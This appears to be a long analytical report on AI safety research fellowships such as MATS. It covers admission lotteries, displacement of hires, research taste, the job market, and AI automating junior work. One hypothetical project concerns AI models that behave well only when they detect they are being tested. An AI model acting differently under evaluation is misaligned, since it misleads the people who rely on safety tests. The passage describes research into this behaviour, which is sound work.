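A study of near misses estimates a fellowship's effect on people who barely got in. The commenter with experience at ML4Good thought this missed the point, because the best three people on a bootcamp of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. ML4Good runs the course mainly for those top few, and comparing the 15th and 16th candidates doesn't measure how much it helped them.

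The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to people near the admission cutoff. But a fellowship could change more careers near the cutoff and still do most of its good among the strongest applicants. Suppose an outstanding researcher is worth 20 ordinary ones, and a fellowship raises such a person's chance of entering the field by only 5 percentage points. The expected gain is 20 × 0.05, or 1 ordinary researcher. If the fellowship raises the chance by 30 points for someone near the cutoff who would be an ordinary researcher, the expected gain is 0.3.

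The objection therefore holds, and a study of near misses can't show whether a whole programme is worth funding. It's more useful for deciding whether the programme should take 70 people instead of 60. The commenter was also confident that the lowest-rated people admitted almost never turn out to be among the best, which is hard to reconcile with the experience of the senior researcher whose two strongest juniors had seemed unremarkable at first. If organisers often fail to recognise the best people, some of those people will be near or below the admission cutoff, though a study would need a very large sample to include more than a few of them.

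### Should programmes hold a lottery?

A lottery would remove the selection effect without needing four times as many people. One commenter with a background in global health urged MATS to randomise a single round among its best applicants, then follow everyone for three to five years. Others thought it cruel to leave such an important career step to chance, and the commenter agreed that losing a place that way would be hard on the top applicant.

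The reply was that chance already plays a large part, and a programme that admits this is more honest with its applicants. It could explain the lottery in advance and give the losers a certificate stating that they had qualified. The certificate would also improve the study, because winners and losers could both show employers that they had passed selection. Any remaining gap between them would then be due less to prestige and more to what happened on the fellowship.

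A lottery for the last few places at MATS would be much easier to defend than one for every place, which seems unwise because mentors might leave. If mentors could not choose between 40 people for the last 20 places, a lottery could decide, and every mentor would still get someone they considered good enough. Ten such rounds would produce 200 winners and 200 losers, enough to detect an effect of about 14 percentage points. Five programmes running two rounds a year could do this in one year.

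### From placements to researchers gained

Suppose such a study succeeded, and showed how many fellows entered the field because of the programme. The field might still have gained fewer researchers than that, because of displacement. The auditor found that none of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. Both corrections fit into one formula:

net researchers per fellow = (share entering with the programme − share entering without it) × (1 − displacement)

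Displacement here is the fraction of the additional entrants who replace someone equally good. Suppose a fellowship has 60 fellows and 48 of them (80%) enter the field. If 36 of the 60 (60%) would have entered anyway, the programme is responsible for the other 12 entrants. If half of those 12 displaced someone, the field gains six researchers. In the formula, this is (0.80 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10, or one additional researcher for every ten fellows.

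The 60% and the 50% are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on them. With the placement rate fixed at 80%, the formula gives:

| Share who would have entered anyway | No displacement | 50% displacement | 90% displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

The same placement rate could therefore mean one additional researcher for every two fellows or one for every 200. If a place cost $50,000, each additional researcher would cost $100,000 in the first case and $10 million in the second.

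The formula gives everyone who enters the field the same value, so it doesn't account for the outstanding researchers who may produce most of the benefit. It also omits the gain in speed that Kidd cares about most. If the 36 fellows who would have entered anyway each started six months sooner, they would add 18 years of work, or nine if half of it displaced someone else's. Six additional researchers who each worked for five years would add 30. But if only the next two years matter, those six would add 12, and bringing people in sooner would be nearly as valuable as bringing in new ones.

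## Do fellows acquire research judgment?

Twelve weeks is probably too short for most fellows to become much better at choosing research projects, although nobody has measured whether they do. Studies of doctoral students suggest that people learn valuable things from the researchers around them, but that this takes years. MATS has data on the quality of its fellows' plans and on mentors' opinions of them, but these data compare fellows with one another rather than tracking how each fellow changed.

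Employers value research judgment highly. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS called research taste perhaps the most essential and most elusive skill to cultivate.

### A good project and a bad one

Choosing, scoping and abandoning projects well depends partly on instinct. *Research Taste* (Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, 2025) defines research taste as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored MATS fellows, counts intuition as only one part of research taste, alongside conceptual understanding and strategic judgment. He argues that people can learn all of it through practice, feedback and mentorship.

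Suppose Hanna, the software engineer, starts her fellowship worried that AI models behave well only when they can tell that someone is testing them. Spending the twelve weeks building a detector that recognises deception in any model would be a bad choice. She has no agreed set of deceptive answers to try the detector on, and she might not find out until the tenth week whether it works. If it fails, she won't know whether the idea was wrong or she just ran out of time.

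A better project would be to rewrite the questions in one published safety evaluation so that they look less like a test, and see whether a model's answers change. Hanna could have a first result within a week. The people who rely on that evaluation need to know if the answers change, and can trust it a little more if they don't. If her new questions only confuse the model, she will find out early enough to do something else.

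The better project is also the less ambitious one, but judgment involves more than preferring small projects. Three other groups may have already run this experiment, or the evaluation may be one that nobody uses any more. An experienced researcher would probably know this, but Hanna might not.

### Why it takes so long to learn

Hanna usually finds out within minutes if her code is faulty, but it takes months to find out whether she chose a good project. Even then she can't be sure, because a good question can come to nothing because of a bug, and a poor one can lead to a popular paper. She also never sees how the projects she turned down would have gone. In twelve weeks she might make only one or two such choices, though she would make many smaller ones, such as which experiment to run next. Nanda recommends that people early in their careers concentrate on the skills with faster feedback.

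Experienced researchers also disagree about which projects are good. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS expected to accept 80 fellows, but its 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223. To choose among the mentors, MATS sought opinions on research directions from experts with a range of views about alignment, which would hardly have been necessary if the experts agreed. A fellow could therefore show the same proposal to two good mentors and get opposite advice.

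In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when experience gives people trustworthy intuitions. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, concluding that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable clues and enough opportunity to learn what those clues mean.

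Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't have such reliable signs to learn from. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, their forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers, probably because the events were too complex for anyone to predict.

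Alignment research contains problems of both kinds. A mentor judging whether an experiment will produce a clear result in a fortnight has seen many such experiments succeed and fail. Judging whether a line of research will make far more powerful AI safer in five years is closer to political forecasting. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. For example, auditors may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a mentor might be an excellent guide to running a project but a poor guide to which projects matter.

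Hanna would find it hard to tell which kind of advice she was getting, because mentors could sound equally sure of both. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Something milder could happen in alignment. If a well-known mentor calls a topic promising, fellows may take it up and cite one another's papers, making it look successful whether or not it has made AI safer.

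Kahneman and Klein estimate from earlier research that a chess master needs about 10,000 hours of practice. A twelve-week fellowship provides 480 hours, but most skills take less practice than chess. People can also learn from cases they haven't handled themselves. Experienced fire commanders, for example, have imagined and talked about many fires besides the ones they fought. Hanna could do something similar by writing down what she expects her mentor to say before each meeting, or by reading a paper's introduction and guessing the result. She would get far more feedback this way than from her own project, though some of it would only teach her to predict her mentor.

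### Four years of students' writing

The researchers who studied boot camps for PhD students also produced some of the best data on how research skill develops. In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development* (2019), Feldon, Litson and colleagues followed 336 biology students at 53 universities through the first four years of their PhDs and analysed data from 297 of them. The students were apparently the same cohort as in the boot-camp study.

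As in the boot-camp study, two raters scored each student's own research writing every year without knowing who wrote it. The 12 skills they scored did not include choosing a question worth asking, so the scores measure only part of research judgment.

About 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years, and another 13% got worse and then recovered. The remaining half stayed at much the same level or declined slightly. Since half of these PhD students did research for four years without measurably improving in these skills, it would be surprising if most fellows improved a lot in three months.

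The scores may understate what the students learned, because the raters judged only the writing, and a student's fourth-year draft may tackle a harder problem than their first-year proposal. Also, 31% of the scores were missing in the first year and 57% in the fourth. Feldon and colleagues found no clear sign that the scores were missing in a non-random way, though this kind of test can't rule that out.

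They then looked for features of the students' laboratories that predicted steady improvement. The clearest predictor was postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a doctorate) taking part in lab discussions. Having a postdoc in the lab who didn't join in made no detectable difference. Principal investigators are the professors who run the labs and formally supervise the students. Neither their part in the lab's work nor the students' reports of faculty mentoring significantly predicted improvement.

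Feldon and colleagues found that the odds of students improving steadily were 4.2 times as high in labs where postdocs took part in discussions. They describe these students as over four times as likely to improve, but a ratio of odds is different from a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of students improve steadily in labs where postdocs stay out of discussions, multiplying the odds by 4.2 raises this to 51%, which is about two and a half times as likely. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.6 to 11.1, so on the same assumption the true figure could be from 28% to 74%.

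The study did little to separate the effect of the lab from the effect of who joins it. Strong students may seek out labs with lively discussions, and labs where postdocs speak up may be better run in other ways. The students themselves reported who took part, and a keen student who never misses a discussion is more likely to notice the postdocs there. Feldon and colleagues also tested 78 possible predictors. They corrected for this, but a finding from so many tests still needs replication.

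If nearly all professors take part in discussions, there is little variation from which to detect an effect, so the result for them doesn't show that supervisors are useless. Still, a student would plausibly learn more from someone at the next bench than from a busy professor. In interviews with 82 of the students, those who talked about postdocs mentioned hands-on teaching and feedback most often.

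If the same is true of fellowships, the weekly hour with a famous mentor may matter less than organisers assume, and research managers and more experienced fellows may matter more. MATS alumni would probably agree, since more of them credited much of the programme's value to their peers than to their mentors. A fellowship could easily test this by randomly assigning some fellows to a weekly discussion with a former fellow.

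### When the professors disappeared

Strong students usually go to strong departments, so it's hard to tell how much the department contributes. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, addressed this problem by studying the dismissal of professors in Nazi Germany. In April 1933, the government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. By the end of 1934, it had dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, among them John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen's department lost more than half its staff, while some lost nobody.

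Waldinger gathered data on everyone who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938, and followed their careers for decades. He compared the change in students' outcomes at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that didn't. The dismissals had nothing to do with how good the students were, so if students at the affected departments did worse afterwards, the loss of professors was the likely cause.

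The effects were large. Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and their chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

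The matching of students and professors is much less of a problem here than in the study of biology labs. But students who chose a department after 1933 could see what had happened to it, and the best may have gone elsewhere. Some students also lost their supervisor halfway through a thesis, which would have set them back even if the replacement had been just as good.

The results also don't show what the students learned. A great mathematician might teach a student to recognise a good problem, or might just hand them one. Both would help the student publish, but only the first would improve their judgment. Waldinger mentions both contacts and skills as reasons why a better university helps. The effects on later careers suggest that students gained something more lasting than a thesis topic, though an early success can help someone for years.

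The dismissals seem to have mattered much less to established scientists. *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study, found that the quality of a professor's own department did not affect the professor's productivity. Newcomers depend more on the people around them, perhaps because they don't yet know anyone elsewhere. This is encouraging for fellowships, which mostly place newcomers among good researchers. It also supports Ryan Kidd's view that MATS should work to keep its best mentors, although the students Waldinger studied had their professors for far longer than the twelve weeks of MATS.

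### Mentors who went on to win prizes

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, came closer to asking whether judgment passes from one person to another. They used records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Because talented students choose talented mentors, they sorted mentors into groups of six who were similar on 11 measures, including publications, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize.

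The comparison includes the prizewinner's students only if they graduated before the prize. When they chose their mentor, nothing in the public record distinguished the future winner from the other five mentors. Yet in the raw data, they were 5.2 times as likely as the other mentors' students to win prizes themselves, and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues estimated these ratios at 2.1 and 1.4.

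They suggest that the future winners passed on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to write down and mostly learn face to face. Their examples include selecting problems and framing research questions, both central to research judgment. Roberta Sinatra, who studies social systems at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Chemistry World that the study was impressive for its careful treatment of confounding factors. She also accepted the idea of hidden know-how.

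However, the matching relies on students knowing no more than the 11 measures show, and a good student who spends an afternoon in a laboratory might well notice who has the best ideas. Ma and colleagues found that the two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests they seemed about equally promising. But a mentor who has won a major prize can also nominate former students for prizes, which would help them even if they had learned nothing special.

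The most successful protégés worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues conclude that protégés benefit most when they break away from their mentors. That may be right, but part of the pattern arises because people with longer careers have more time to publish without their mentors. Someone who leaves research after three papers with their supervisor has written 100% of their papers with a mentor.

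For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students were cited less than the other students, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37. After that, they were cited more. Someone comparing the two groups after five years would have concluded that the future prizewinners were the weaker mentors. Alignment programmes usually count jobs and publications within a year or two, so they could similarly underrate a mentor who encourages fellows to try something difficult.

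### What MATS has measured

In 2023, MATS reported that fellows in one cohort rated their research ability higher, on average, by the end of the program. But people can report an improvement that doesn't show up in their test scores, as interns did in the journal club trial.

The unsigned 2026 analyses of MATS's data go further, because they include other people's assessments. Reviewers score the research plan that every fellow writes during the programme. The plan sets out what the fellow intends to study and how, so a good score might be a sign of good judgment. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (the initials stand for the plans' names) compares these scores with mentors' ratings and with later publications. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and the other measure rank fellows in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

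| Cohort | Plan score and mentor's rating | Plan score and having published | Plan score and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Eighth | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Ninth | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Even the highest of these is low. If the scores follow a bell curve, then for any two fellows in the seventh cohort, the one with the higher-scoring plan also has the higher mentor rating about 58% of the time. In the ninth cohort it's about 52%, barely better than chance. The plan scores are almost unrelated to who published, though fellows in the ninth cohort had had little time to publish.

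MATS notes that the correlation with mentors' ratings has fallen with each cohort. Each cohort had between 72 and 98 fellows, so the decline could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the seventh cohort (roughly 0 to 0.44) and the ninth (roughly −0.15 to 0.27) overlap.

These relationships may be weak because reviewers and mentors value different things, especially since the ninth cohort's scoring scheme gave weight to reducing AI risk as well as to research skill. The scores may also be unreliable. If the true correlation between plan quality and a fellow's performance were 0.5, and half of the variation in both the plan scores and the performance scores were random error, the observed correlation would be only 0.25. According to MATS, former fellows graded the plans in winter 2023–24, and they may not have chosen many projects themselves. MATS could test the scores' reliability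 by checking how closely two reviewers agree about the same plan.

Mentors' ratings are an imperfect standard too. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, but not research taste. MATS asked mentors about taste in an earlier round but left the results out of its report. A single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, so a mentor who rates a fellow highly on one usually rates them highly on the others. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which one good impression affects every rating, though some fellows may also just be good at everything. Either way, we can't tell from the ratings whether a fellow who is good at running experiments is also good at choosing which ones to run.

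Fellows seem to have some of what mentors value before the fellowship begins. MATS reports that in its eighth and ninth cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence on the application form looked like a meaningful predictor of mentors' later ratings. That would be a selection effect, though the samples were too small to be sure.

### The test for applicants

For summer 2026, MATS tried to measure research taste directly by giving applicants to some mentors a written test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. An applicant whom a mentor wanted outscored one whom no mentor wanted 63% of the time. The combined score from the rest of the application did about as well, at 62%.

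| Result on the test | Applicants | Share whom a mentor wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Met expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The test seems to measure something the rest of the application misses, since the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, using both raised the 62% to 67%, although the confidence interval for the improvement just includes zero.

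Applicants with high scores were more popular with mentors, but some mentors had presumably asked for the test because they meant to use the results, so this doesn't show that the test measures judgment. A better check would be to see whether high scorers go on to choose better projects. MATS couldn't do this when it ran the analysis in May 2026, because the fellows had barely started and it had no ratings of their work, but it could now.

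The suspected cheats averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.4 of the applicants who exceeded expectations, which is a warning to anyone who wants to use such a test. MATS may have been more suspicious of high scores, but an AI tool could probably already answer about as well as the best applicants. People who take the test at home could now get even more help.

These figures can't show that fellows acquired judgment. Applicants take the taste test before they arrive, reviewers score each plan once, and mentors rate each fellow for their work on the programme. Even if plan scores and mentors' ratings agreed perfectly, MATS would know which fellows had the best judgment but not whether they had it on the first day.

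Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Fellows might still become more independent in that time without employers being able to see it yet. But a fellow's output at the end of the programme is weak evidence of research judgment, because the mentor may have come up with the question behind a good paper. The employers wanted mentors to fill in a structured evaluation that covers research taste and independence separately. This would help them with hiring, though mentors' ratings would need to vary more than those MATS has collected so far.

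### Rating proposals blind

A fellowship could measure improvement by adapting what Feldon and colleagues did with PhD students. On the first day, each fellow would get four hours to write a two-page research proposal without a mentor's help. It would state the question, why the answer matters, what experiment to run first, and what result would make the fellow give up. On the last day, each fellow would write another on a different topic. Half the fellows would get the topics in the opposite order, in case one was easier.

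The organisers would then remove names and dates, shuffle the proposals, and send each to two experienced researchers from outside the programme. Raters should come from different schools of thought, and the organisers should publish how often the raters agree. If the raters hardly agree, the scores can't show whether anyone has improved, but the disagreement would show that the field has no common standard of judgment to teach.

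The organisers would also need a comparison group, because people may write a better second proposal just from having written a first. The 63 applicants on MATS's waiting lists would be suitable, except any who later got a place. MATS would probably have to pay them, which would cost about $25,000 for eight hours each at $50 an hour. With 120 fellows, there would be 366 proposals, two per person, and two raters who spent 15 minutes on each would need 183 hours in total. If people's first and second scores correlated at 0.5, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.44 standard deviations.

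Fellows might learn only to write the sort of proposal that senior researchers like. To check for this, the organisers could add a test with known answers. They could show fellows the opening plans of 20 old projects and ask them to predict which produced a clear result and which their teams abandoned. Fellows would take the test at the start and end of the programme, with different projects each time. The mentors should take it as well. If they predict no better than new fellows, they probably have little of this judgment to pass on.

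## Does the field need more junior researchers?

The field probably needs junior researchers less than it needs people who can supervise them. Employers report many applicants and a shortage of senior staff, and AI systems now do much of the coding that organisations used to give newcomers. But the evidence is mostly interviews, and nobody has published the hiring data that would show whether the field lacks people or jobs for them.

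### When a hire adds a researcher

A placement adds directly to the field only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone weaker. If Hanna, the software engineer, beats an equally good runner-up to a job, the effect on the field depends on what the runner-up does next. He may take a job at another alignment organisation and displace someone there, who then displaces someone else. The field gains a researcher if the last person in this chain fills a post that would have stayed empty, but if that person gives up and returns to ordinary software work, one researcher has only replaced another.

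The amount of displacement, and so the net number of researchers a fellowship adds, depends on how employers hire. Suppose an employer can pay and supervise only one person and always picks the best applicant. Training more people does very little for this employer. If applicants' ability follows a bell curve, doubling their number from 500 to 1,000 raises the expected ability of the person hired by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the employer instead relies on assessments that correlate with ability at only 0.5, the gain is about 0.1.

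Another employer might have a fixed standard and leave the post empty until someone meets it. One more applicant who meets the standard then adds one researcher to the field. People who want to expand fellowships tend to assume employers are like this, while their critics tend to assume employers have more good candidates than posts.

### More fellows than posts

In late April 2026, a newcomer to AI safety reviewed all the posts and documents they could find about hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years. The reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. They concluded that the field was good at producing young researchers but short of research managers, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and senior researchers who could act as mentors. They still favoured starting new programmes if those programmes aimed at more senior people or at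 these gaps.

Several of the review's claims rest on unpublished work. The reviewer reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many take fewer people than they have room for, but both claims come from the reviewer's own research, then unpublished. The claim that senior operations staff are in short supply rests partly on five unpublished interviews. The reviewer gives no source for the figure of 2,000 to 2,500. Published acceptance rates are mostly a little higher than 3%. Pivotal puts programmes like its own at 1% to 5%, and MATS and ARENA each made offers to about 5% or 6% of applicants in their latest rounds.

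The reviewer also warns that much of the published material comes from MATS and a few grantmakers. Any agreement between the review and MATS is therefore partly due to the review drawing on MATS's own material.

There are roughly 2,000 fellows a year. McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, after the number had taken three years to double. Even if it doubled again in a single year, there would be fewer than one new post for every three fellows. The share of all fellows who go on to work in the field is probably lower than the 80% that some programmes report for their own alumni. At that rate, 1,600 fellows would join the field each year, more than McAleese's estimate for everyone in AI safety, including non-technical staff.

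The gap may be smaller than it looks. Some people complete two fellowships in a year, so the total overstates the number of people. Others return to a doctorate, and McAleese may have missed people whom the programmes would count. But the number of fellowships is still growing. OpenAI, for example, opened a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Permanent posts seem unlikely to be growing as fast.

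### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a field with plenty of talented junior researchers but too few people to mentor them. The quality of mentoring falls when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, so an organisation may be unable to grow even if it has funding.

This makes employers extremely selective. A bad hire costs them a salary and takes up the time of a senior researcher they can't replace. So they look for people who need almost no supervision, usually those with years of experience. A junior who could become excellent after a year of close supervision is a poor choice for an employer whose senior researchers don't have time to provide it.

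MATS found that some larger organisations had enough senior staff to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. More trained juniors would not have helped these organisations either.

Research leads at frontier labs also distinguished research from implementation. Someone who puts a safety technique into a product has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can't learn to do this outside a lab, and labs mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. Fellowship alumni therefore have little chance at some of the jobs that an outsider might count as demand for safety researchers.

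These are one interviewer's impressions of conversations with people MATS chose, so they are weak quantitative evidence. MATS also has an interest in the subject because it runs one of the largest fellowships. But a finding that employers can't absorb the people it trains is awkward for MATS to publish, which makes the finding more credible.

Mentors seem to be less scarce for short fellowships than for long-term jobs. For winter 2024–25, mentors asked MATS for far more fellows than it planned to take, so many researchers seem willing to supervise someone for three months when a fellowship handles recruitment, housing and pay. An employer needs someone to supervise a new colleague for years. Strong mentors may also be much rarer than strong fellows, as Ryan Kidd of MATS believes.

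### A fellowship as a long job interview

The hiring signal the interviewees trusted most was that they, or someone whose judgment they knew, had worked with the candidate. They preferred this to credentials, interviews and even publications. They found ordinary academic references nearly useless because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

A fellowship produces this kind of evidence. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of its first cohort of fellows joined the company full-time after working with its researchers for months.

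A fellowship can be valuable even if the fellows learn nothing, because it shows employers who can work independently. Suppose half of a group of promising candidates can do so, and nobody can tell which half from their applications. An employer who hires one at random has a 50% chance of getting someone independent. If the employer first watches three of them for a summer, the chance that at least one is independent is 88%. A good researcher then gets a job instead of spending a year applying for one, and a senior researcher doesn't spend a year working with the wrong person.

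However, if screening is the main benefit, a twelve-week program is an inefficient way to provide it. Some of the people MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which they thought could assess four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Cutting twelve weeks to four would by itself only triple the number, so they may have had in mind a longer fellowship or a less intensive trial. Four weeks might also be too short, since employers complained that even after three months they often couldn't tell who could work without close supervision.

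The benefit of screening also levels off as programmes expand. Employers with 50 vacancies need perhaps a few hundred vetted candidates, and another thousand add little. Once thousands of applicants have a fellowship on their CVs, it no longer helps them stand out, and its absence may count against people who never had the chance to do one.

### Founders, outsiders and future mentors

The most direct way to address a shortage of jobs is to train people who create them. By MATS's count, a tenth of its earlier alumni have created jobs. Pivotal lists three organisations founded by its 129 alumni from seven cohorts (PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai). If one fellow in 50 starts an organisation that grows to employ ten people, a cohort of 100 eventually creates 20 jobs. Those jobs are well worth having, but they would employ only a fifth of the cohort.

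New organisations also need money and senior staff, so they run into some of the same shortages. The 2026 reviewer cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and sometimes pass over good projects because they have no time to look at them. The reviewer found no solid evidence on whether the field has too few founders.

Fellowships could also bring in people whom the field's usual networks miss. Another set of 25 interviews in 2026, with 18 professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people on the hiring side, suggests that many capable people get stuck trying to enter the field. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and government. Five of the seven people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested candidates' familiarity with the AI safety community rather than their professional competence.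 Seven of the professionals had reached a point where they felt they couldn't keep trying.

This is an argument for helping people change careers, but most of these people weren't junior. The newest programmes seem to reflect that. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid fellowship for senior security professionals among its latest additions. In November 2026, Anthropic took applications for a residency of six weeks to six months, aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic pays residents the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, compared with $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year, for its ordinary fellows. Part of the difference is that senior people would be giving up better-paid jobs, but Anthropic probably wouldn't pay so much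 to retrain them if it already had enough experienced researchers.

Supporters of expansion can also reply that junior researchers eventually become mentors, so a field that stops training newcomers because it has too few senior people will still have too few in five years. Some alumni may be able to teach much sooner, since the study of biology PhD students suggested that people just one step ahead can be good teachers.

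Whether there will be time for this depends on how fast AI improves. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that an AI company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human team without AI. If this forecast is right, someone who starts a fellowship next summer is very unlikely to become a senior mentor before the work changes completely. Getting people into useful jobs a few months sooner would then matter a great deal, as Kidd argues, and training them for the 2030s would matter much less.

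Their forecast relies heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. A funder who is unsure about the timing would be wise to keep training some future mentors, but shouldn't justify a large expansion mainly by what the fellows might do in 2032.

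### Trained people who leave for capabilities work

A fellowship could do harm if it trains people who then help to build more powerful AI. Only one of the 72 people who answered MATS's 2024 survey worked on capabilities, but someone apparently at MATS later commented that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job. If so, about 11% of the people in these two groups work on capabilities, several times the share in the survey. The survey may have missed some of them, or more alumni may have moved into capabilities since.

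Defenders of MATS argue that even a much worse ratio would be acceptable because so few people work on safety. One gave a hypothetical example of a field with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would fall from ten to seven. The commenter at MATS thought that one new safety researcher might make up for 100 new capabilities researchers, but considered ten a reasonable guess too.

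The example assumes that the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is what matters. If 500 more capabilities researchers cause dangerous systems to arrive several months sooner, the 1,500 safety researchers have less time to finish their work. Another commenter objected that safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. Methods that make current models behave well may make them easier to deploy and sell without helping to control much more powerful ones. On that view, some alumni in safety jobs should be counted as capabilities researchers.

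With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the losses would outweigh the gains only if the average capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher did good. That seems unlikely for most junior staff, who are a tiny part of a very large industry. The risk seems more serious for the few exceptional researchers, because even one of them could significantly speed up a lab's progress.

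### What is left for a junior to do

When MATS interviewed technical organisations, most still wanted "Iterators", MATS's name for people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. But they expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years. Most also expected "Connectors", who come up with new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over the daily work of running experiments.

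That change may be coming sooner than they expected. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

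The human times that METR compares models against are closer to a junior researcher's than a senior one's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they are best understood as the times of someone with little or no context, such as a new hire or freelance contractor. A fellow in their first month also has little context. If a mentor can describe an experiment clearly enough for a new fellow to code it in three days, there is now a fair chance that a model could do it instead, and the mentor would have the result the same afternoon.

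METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a randomised pilot, gives some idea of how quickly the human share of the work is shrinking. Participants had eight hours of active time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster, using either the model Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was one well-defined task with a score anyone could check, and much of alignment research isn't like that.

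Models are weaker on tasks where someone has to judge the quality of the work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. METR's staff are experts, though, and a better comparison for this purpose would be evaluations designed by new fellows, which might not have cleared the bar either.

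Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real research. Naam compared extrapolations from METR's tasks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These gaps are a strong reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour benchmark result can do 27 hours of a real researcher's work.

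But the 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work may not protect junior jobs for long. If performance on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would trail the benchmarks by only about 18 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October, so the delay could be considerably longer.

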